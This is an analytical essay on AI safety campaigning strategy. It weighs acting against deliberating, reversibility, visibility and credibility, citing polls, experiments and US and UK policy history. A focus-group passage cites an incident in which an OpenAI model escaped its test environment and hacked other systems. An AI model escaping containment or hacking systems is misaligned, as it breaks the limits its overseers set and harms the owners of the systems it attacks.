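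The association of 80,000 Hours with earning to give has lasted much longer than the effects in the framing experiments, even though the organisation has repeatedly corrected it. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons. Most people pay it very little attention, so they seldom revise their first impression. Old articles stay online, and journalists draw on them for new ones. An organisation's early message also attracts people who agree with it, and they make the organisation harder to change.

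Journalists and readers kept repeating 80,000 Hours' message about earning to give after the organization stopped promoting it, whereas nobody repeats the message in a framing experiment once the researchers stop. To predict whether an effect will fade, a group should therefore ask who else has a reason to keep it going. For example, opponents of licensing would replay a disastrous interview for years, but hardly anyone would repeat a dull private briefing.

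The example is limited because 80,000 Hours does not report how many people still think it mainly recommends earning to give, or whether that number is falling.

It also tells the story of Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who realised in 1847 that handwashing could save patients' lives. Infections on his unit fell steeply. But after miscommunications and political conflicts in the hospital, his colleagues came to regard him as a crank and demoted him. They gave up handwashing, and thousands of patients died over the following decades. His bad reputation outlasted the benefit, which disappeared once he lost his position. 80,000 Hours concludes that he should have worked on his relationships and explained himself better. That seems right, but it is advice about how to act rather than a reason to wait, because patients would have died if he had stayed silent for a year.

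### An executive order and two institutes

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, so it lasted less than 15 months.

Anyone who expected the order to lock in an approach, whether good or bad, was wrong. This was easy to foresee, because any president can revoke a predecessor's order.

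The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up to test advanced models soon after the order, survived under another name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced in June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The centre would still test models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also be the industry's main contact in the government and defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

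Britain had renamed its institute four months earlier. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, gain a team working on criminal misuse, and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the government could not ignore possible dangers from AI models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them.

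People who had campaigned for the two institutes thus kept a good part of what they wanted. Both governments still had staff who could test advanced models, and building such teams again from nothing would have taken time. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, presents the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission, which is a generous reading. An institution can continue after it has abandoned its founders' purpose, and can even work against that purpose. A campaigner who had helped to found the American institute might now find it lobbying against a European safety rule that the campaigner supported.

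Some federal oversight then came back. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, calls this a major change from his earlier hands-off approach. She reports that Trump had backed away from an earlier draft, which was partly inspired by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly.

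The new arrangement is voluntary and deals mainly with cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises it because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standards and decides which models meet them. The White House finalised a framework for the tests in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

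This looks a little like the last column of the table on salience. Oversight in 2026 may be partly due to the 2023 order, since some of the people and methods were already in place. But a powerful new model would probably have pushed the government towards testing anyway.

### Laws that protect companies may last longer

A president can't repeal a statute alone, but some statutes last much longer than others. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law after two years. Congress took 40 years to overhaul the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which Sachs considered the least effective American law of its kind.

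Part of the explanation may be who wanted each law changed. AI companies fought Colorado's law, while the chemical industry had little reason to want a stricter Act. If this pattern is common, the law the five campaigners hope for would be easier to reverse than the one they fear. AI companies would keep trying to weaken a law that restrained them, while the three largest would pay lobbyists to defend a law that protected them. Two cases are not enough to establish the pattern, but it gives defenders of deliberation a better argument than a general warning that laws are hard to repeal.

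Fading effects don't by themselves favour acting. In the worked example, waiting lost its advantage when the group could undo half of the harm but keep all of the gains. If half of the gains faded too, waiting would again be better, by 1.26 before any interim cost, which is half its advantage when everything is permanent. If the harm from other people's laws and framings also faded by half, the interim cost would halve too, and the group should make the same decision as if nothing faded.

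Waiting looks better when the possible harm would outlast the possible gain, as with the licensing law, and acting looks better when only the gain would last. For example, an expert who applies for a place on a standards committee risks a rejection that people will soon forget, but might improve rules that stay in force for years.

### Acting while keeping a way back

A group can sometimes make an action easier to reverse. Aird suggests running a pilot first, which for the campaigners could be the three-month trial in one town. A pilot can show whether the full campaign would help and also how long the effects last, so it is useful even to a group already fairly sure of its message.

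Legislators can add a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless they renew it. If the campaigners are unsure whether licensing will protect the public or the largest companies, they could ask for a law that lasts five years. Its supporters would then have to win another vote to keep it, so its critics wouldn't need to find a majority for repeal.

Sunset clauses offer weaker protection than they seem to. Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then made most of them permanent in 2006. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons, however, expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A well-organised industry can get a temporary favour renewed or wait for a temporary restriction to run out. Sunset clauses may therefore fail in the cases that worry campaigners most.

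Whether a law counts as temporary also depends on how soon people expect the decisive events. The congressional draft of June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Someone who expects AI to take over most AI research in 2040 could regard the override as an experiment, while someone who expects this in 2027 would see it as covering the whole period in which state laws might have helped.

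A review date is milder, because it requires someone to re-examine the evidence but leaves the law in force. California's SB 53, for instance, requires a state agency to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers. Annual review suits a field where definitions go out of date quickly, though legislators can ignore the recommendations.

Before the launch, the five campaigners could write down what would make them stop, such as open opposition from a party that had been neutral, and ask an outsider to check after three months whether any of it has happened. 80,000 Hours warns that people find it hard to abandon a strategy once they have hired staff for it, so it would help to hire few people before that review.

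### When nobody knows how long an effect will last

Critics can object that reversibility is easier to judge in hindsight. Nobody knew in advance that 80,000 Hours would remain associated with earning to give, or that the American institute would outlast the order. If defenders of deliberation can call any action they dislike irreversible, the distinction does little to answer the charge that their argument proves too much.

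People can't predict the fate of a particular campaign, but they do know something about how long the effects of different kinds of action last. The effect of a single article on opinion usually fades within weeks, and an executive order may be revoked whenever the presidency changes hands. A defender of deliberating first who claims that a private briefing will do permanent damage has to explain what would make the damage last.

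The uncertainty that remains matters a great deal, though. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the damage from a bad interview lasts six weeks and a 10% chance that it lasts 20 years. The expected duration is then

0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 20 ≈ 2.1 years,

and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case. Knowing that such damage usually fades is therefore not enough to dismiss it. But the same arithmetic applies to a good interview with a small chance of changing the debate for 20 years, so this is no reason to count only the harms. And if only the next three years matter, the expected duration falls to about 0.4 years.

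Desk research may not reduce this uncertainty much, because people often learn how long an effect lasts only by causing it. The five campaigners could learn more from a pilot in 30 similar towns, randomly assigning ten to no campaign, ten to a one-month campaign and ten to a year-long campaign. Surveys in all 30 towns would then trace Aird's three curves for public concern about AI. If concern in the one-month towns returned to the level of the towns with no campaign, the campaigners could worry less about a failed national launch and would also know that a successful one would need funding for years. The surveys could not show what happens when a national party takes up the issue or an opponent keeps replaying an interview.

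## Do visibility and credibility change the verdict?

Defenders of deliberating first judge an action's risk not only by how long its effects will last, but also by how many people will notice it and how well qualified the people taking it are. If these distinctions hold up, the five campaigners need not wait until the strategy is clear. They could take small actions that few people will notice now, and leave the large public ones to people with more experience.

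### Failing in public

Outsiders often judge a whole field by its most visible mistake. 80,000 Hours expects larger and higher-profile failures to do more damage, especially if they are scandalous or entertaining. If a low-profile project fails, it is unlikely to attract much attention. People who are unsure about publishing an idea should therefore consider sharing it privately with a chosen group.

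The most striking example in the article is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was earning to give, and 80,000 Hours calls the collapse a huge setback for the reputation of every area he was associated with, which included AI safety. About six months later, the heads of three leading laboratories signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, so the disgrace did not keep eminent people away from the subject for long. Bankman-Fried was famous, but he hid what he was doing with his customers' money, and the damage would have been smaller if outsiders had seen it sooner.

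Private meetings can also make it harder for other people to get a hearing. 80,000 Hours imagines someone who pitches a half-finished idea to one millionaire after another and keeps coming across as naive. The donors turn the idea down and are then less willing to meet anyone else with a similar one. Legislators might react to the five campaigners in the same way. Only a few legislators in any capital take a close interest in AI, so a run of bad briefings could make most of them reluctant to take similar meetings, even if no journalist heard about it.

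Publicity is most dangerous when it introduces people to a subject. This was more of a worry for AI safety in 2017 than it is now, since few television viewers in 2026 would first hear that AI might be dangerous from the campaigners' interview.

### Matching the person to the project

80,000 Hours wants people to bring more expertise, vetting and caution as their influence grows. Someone who runs a few events at a university needs little vetting, while someone who advocates a major change in government policy needs a lot. It generally suggests working in a field for at least one to three years before leading a high-stakes project. It allows for emergencies such as COVID-19, when some people who could help had no time to train first.

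80,000 Hours also thinks that people who already have the skills and contacts should probably take on the risky projects that others should avoid. A licensing campaign might be reckless if five newcomers ran it but sensible if five former regulators did. The strict version of the deliberation argument doesn't allow for this difference, because it requires everyone to wait until the strategy is clear.

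Experience brings its own problem, because colleagues contradict people less as they become more successful. It is also hard to tell who is an expert on a new subject. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled AI researchers knew little about basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least worried. This may be partly because worried people read more about the subject. Still, campaigners who consulted only eminent computer scientists could be reassured by people who know little about AI safety.

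80,000 Hours' account of Semmelweis and handwashing is broadly right, but the details complicate its lesson. Semmelweis was a trained doctor at the Vienna General Hospital, one of Europe's leading hospitals. In May 1847 he made the staff of his maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the death rate among mothers fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. His fixed-term post ended in March 1849 and his superior chose not to renew it, which was not exactly a demotion.

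Semmelweis's friends announced his results in a medical journal in late 1847, but he did not publish his own full account until 1861. He then wrote open letters accusing leading obstetricians of murder. His credentials and excellent evidence did not protect him. His case gives little support to the advice to keep a low profile, since he said little for years and left others to explain his theory, which some of them got wrong. Tact might not have saved him either, because his explanation conflicted with what most doctors believed about disease.

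### Whom do people believe?

Americans say they trust scientists on AI much more than they trust the heads of AI companies. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a May poll in which 54% trusted independent scientists at least somewhat to make decisions about AI, compared with 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the heads of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that people looked to university researchers and international bodies for guidance on AI safety, though one in five trusted nobody.

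People who name a scientist in a poll may still be persuaded just as easily by someone else. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested this with 2,142 Americans. They randomly assigned people to read a short text, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist, that presented AI as either good or bad for the environment. A control group read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the bad news lowered people's belief that AI would help the environment by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 from a journalist. The good news raised it by about 20 points with either messenger. The messenger made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes measured, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

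This is evidence against the idea that the messenger matters more than the message. But scientists and journalists are both respectable sources, and nobody in the experiment heard from an unprepared activist. People also need more trust in a source to accept a warning about extinction than to accept a claim about electricity use, which is easy to believe from almost anyone.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups on such warnings. The firm's July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about the technology their own companies make. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the three men with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test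 environment and hacked others. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect.

The firm did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain the whole difference in results. If it does, that is encouraging for people without credentials, because five unknown campaigners can describe an incident as well as a chief executive can.

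### How do people take alarming messages?

Some researchers fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people seemed to consider present harms slightly less serious after reading about catastrophe, but this effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

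People may believe a warning and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would lead Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative. They showed 1,063 people four messages at a time, from a set of 18, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last of six themes. This method measures only the messages' relative strength, so even those in last place might persuade people. The study also didn't require anyone to sign anything.

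A longer argument may work better than a slogan. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers of 89 people before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

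The audience had chosen to come, the study had no control group, and the speaker was one of its authors. Nobody asked the participants again a month later, when much of the effect may have faded. So the study is only modest evidence that speaking bluntly doesn't necessarily put newcomers off, and it doesn't show how people who would never attend such a talk would react.

### The fear of crying wolf

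After the open letter and the statement on extinction in 2023, some people in AI safety worried that the warnings had succeeded too soon. One of them imagined looking back from 2028. AI would have brought many benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the scientists and politicians who had spoken up would look silly. If truly dangerous AI was still to come, the field would have lost its credibility when it needed it most. Rather than silence, this person proposed saying clearly that nobody knew when the danger would arrive, and staying on good terms with researchers who study present harms, since those researchers might look right in the meantime.

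Others expected that hardly anyone would laugh at the early warnings, because AI would keep doing impressive things. A sceptic replied that impressive systems that seemed harmless would make the warnings look worse.

Three years of rapid AI progress have mostly favoured the optimists in this exchange, and the politicians who took the subject seriously in 2023 do not look foolish today. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, and that more were concerned than excited. AI has also risen quickly among voters' priorities.

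But a warning can still damage the people who give it if they attach a date. Suppose a legislator thinks a group is equally likely to be reliable or alarmist, and the group predicts that AI will pass some milestone by the end of 2027. If reliable groups get such predictions right 80% of the time and alarmist ones 40%, a correct prediction raises the chance that the group is reliable to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%,

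and a wrong one lowers it to 25%. A warning without a date would leave it at 50% for the time being. Several forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Campaigners who repeat that forecast as a certainty are risking far more credibility than the people who signed an undated sentence in 2023.

### Should people say what they think?

Soares believes that the field's caution has done harm. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he complains that people who fear extinction talk to politicians about milder dangers because these sound more respectable. He recalls a dinner with an elected official where the other guests' boldest remark was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with a worry about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

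Soares also points to the reception of his book. He thinks he and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book in private. This shows that some serious people will publicly endorse a blunt message, but it is weaker evidence of how a legislature would vote on one.

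A friend of Soares who helped draft SB 1047 took the governor's veto to mean that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares noticed that national politicians were attacking AI regulation for helping China or protecting big companies, and concluded that they had not understood it as a response to a threat of extinction. He concedes that he and his friend could each fit the events to what they already believed. The friend was later surprised by how good the book's endorsements were, but adds that bluntness working in 2025 does not mean it would have worked in 2023.

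In the discussion below *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one reader made the case for restraint, arguing that a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and asking which opponents would have switched to supporting it. The reader also thought that people in Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that, as far as he could remember, he had expected a franker bill to be less likely to pass but better for the debate.

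Another reader, who put the chance of disaster closer to 25% than 90%, would not simply tell people that AI development should stop, because a coalition that agreed only on stopping might make many possible futures much worse. The reader loosely compared such a coalition to the Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's regime without thinking enough about how it would end.

This objection is about what campaigners should demand, and they can be frank about their fears without demanding more than they can defend. The five campaigners could tell a legislator that AI might kill everyone, that they aren't sure how to prevent it, and that an off switch would be a start. Soares has a good argument against concealing the first of these, but even if the group is frank, it still has to work out which law to ask for.

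### Do radical groups hurt moderate ones?

A careful group still works in the same field as less careful ones. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown over a threat purportedly made by an activist from Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI, another campaign group, condemned violence.

Studies of other movements suggest that radicals can help moderates as well as hurt them. In November 2022 the protest group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* describes surveys of the British public before and after the protest. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more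 with Friends of the Earth. However, people who already felt little connection with moderate groups showed signs of polarisation. The surveys had no comparison group of people who hadn't been exposed to the protest, so other events may explain part of the change.

*They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained support by distancing themselves from radical ones. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* summarises work on protests over animal products. In one experiment, 485 people in Britain read invented news stories about a movement that was nonviolent, was violent, or had a radical wing. A second experiment found that people who already sympathised with a movement's cause reacted more strongly to its choice of tactics. Violence by a few AI protesters might therefore matter most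 to people who already agree with the campaigners.

None of these studies was about AI, and blocking a motorway is very different from saying something alarming on television. The studies give the five campaigners a reason to condemn violence quickly, but not much reason to keep quiet because of how other people campaign.

### How newcomers become credible

Critics object that people often earn credibility by acting. Orpheus went to Washington with little experience of Congress and learned what its staff wanted to know by meeting them. A PauseAI volunteer told Soares's readers that, despite being very bad at organising and lobbying, they had started a local chapter and had some positive effect on a federal representative's office. This is the volunteer's own assessment, but a newcomer who waits to be good at lobbying before trying it might never start.

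80,000 Hours can reply that newcomers should start with small events or take a job under experienced people. This is sensible where such jobs exist, but the first people in a field have nobody to train them.

Vetting can also give each adviser a veto. If any one of ten advisers can stop a project, a good project will probably be blocked even when each adviser is usually right. If more influential projects need more vetting, a project will need approval from more people as it becomes more important. The campaigners can avoid this by asking advisers to name a specific harm and then following the majority, but that gives the most worried adviser less power than some defenders would like.

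### Who checks quiet influence?

Much of the early work in AI safety was low-profile by design. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. This spending produced people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

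Outsiders have little chance to notice when such people make a mistake, whereas opponents will search a public proposal for faults. Insiders may also come to depend on the institutions they meant to influence. One of Soares's readers thought that having many AI safety people work at AI companies weakened the field's message much more than its internal disputes did. An adviser who needs a company's goodwill to keep their access has a reason to soften their criticism, and outsiders cannot tell whether they have done so.

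Private persuasion can also stop having an effect. Soares reports that no member of Congress who praised his book privately was yet willing to endorse it publicly. Another briefing probably wouldn't get these legislators, who may be waiting for voters to care, to speak out. Some groups have therefore turned to the public. ControlAI sponsored an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views.

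### A call, a briefing or a bill

Suppose the five campaigners can do only one of three things this year. They could publish a call to halt the development of more powerful AI. They could privately brief the ten legislators on the committee that deals with AI. Or they could help a friendly legislator introduce a bill that requires an off switch for the largest systems, with a review after three years.

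Both public options would start with some support, at least in the United States. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety.

The three distinctions rank the options differently.

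| | Public call | Private briefing | Bill with a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a mistake lasts | Weeks for most viewers, years if opponents keep repeating it | Usually not long, unless a legislator acts on it | Until parliament changes the law, which the review may make easier |
| How many people notice | Many | Very few | Few at first, many if companies fight it |
| Expertise needed | Little to write it, more to defend it | Enough to answer questions | A lot |

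The example below uses invented numbers to show when each distinction determines the verdict. The harms include damage to the rest of the field, and the figures for the bill already account for the review.

| | Gain if it goes well | Harm if it goes badly | Newcomers' chance of success | Value for newcomers | Experts' chance of success | Value for experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public call | 10 | 8 | 40% | −0.8 | 50% | 1.0 |
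| Private briefing | 2 | 1 | 70% | 1.1 | 80% | 1.4 |
| Bill with a review | 8 | 6 | 40% | −0.4 | 60% | 2.4 |

With these numbers, newcomers should give the briefing and experts should work on the bill. The gains and harms are the same for both groups, so the difference comes from credibility alone. One would expect this pattern from 80,000 Hours' advice.

The pattern depends on the assumption that a failed public call does 8 units of harm. If half of that harm faded, while a successful call still gained 10, the call would be worth 1.6 to newcomers and 3 to experts. That would make it the best choice for both groups, even though it is the most visible option and the newcomers are poorly qualified. If the gain also fell by half, to 5, the call would be worth −0.4 to newcomers and 0.5 to experts, and the original choices would be best again. So the group can't judge visibility without knowing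 how long the good and bad effects of publicity last.

Secrecy causes a different conflict. If the campaigners put a mistaken technical claim in a bill, the companies' lawyers will probably find it within days, but the same claim in a private briefing may become law before anyone who knows better hears it. Suppose this raises the harm of a bad briefing from 1 to 5. The briefing is then worth −0.1 to newcomers, so all three options are worse for them than doing nothing, and they should spend the year learning. The experts should still choose the bill.

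A deadline can matter more than visibility or credibility. If the committee finishes its own draft next Friday, the newcomers have no time to write a bill or gather signatures for a public call, and only a briefing could still change the text. They could publish their briefing notes the same day to reduce the risk that a mistake made in private goes uncorrected.

If protesters outside parliament are already demanding a halt, the campaigners inside can offer the off switch as the moderate alternative, and the Austrian experiment suggests they would gain support by distancing themselves from the protesters. But if the campaigners privately want a halt too, they would be hiding their view from the legislators, which Soares tells people not to do.
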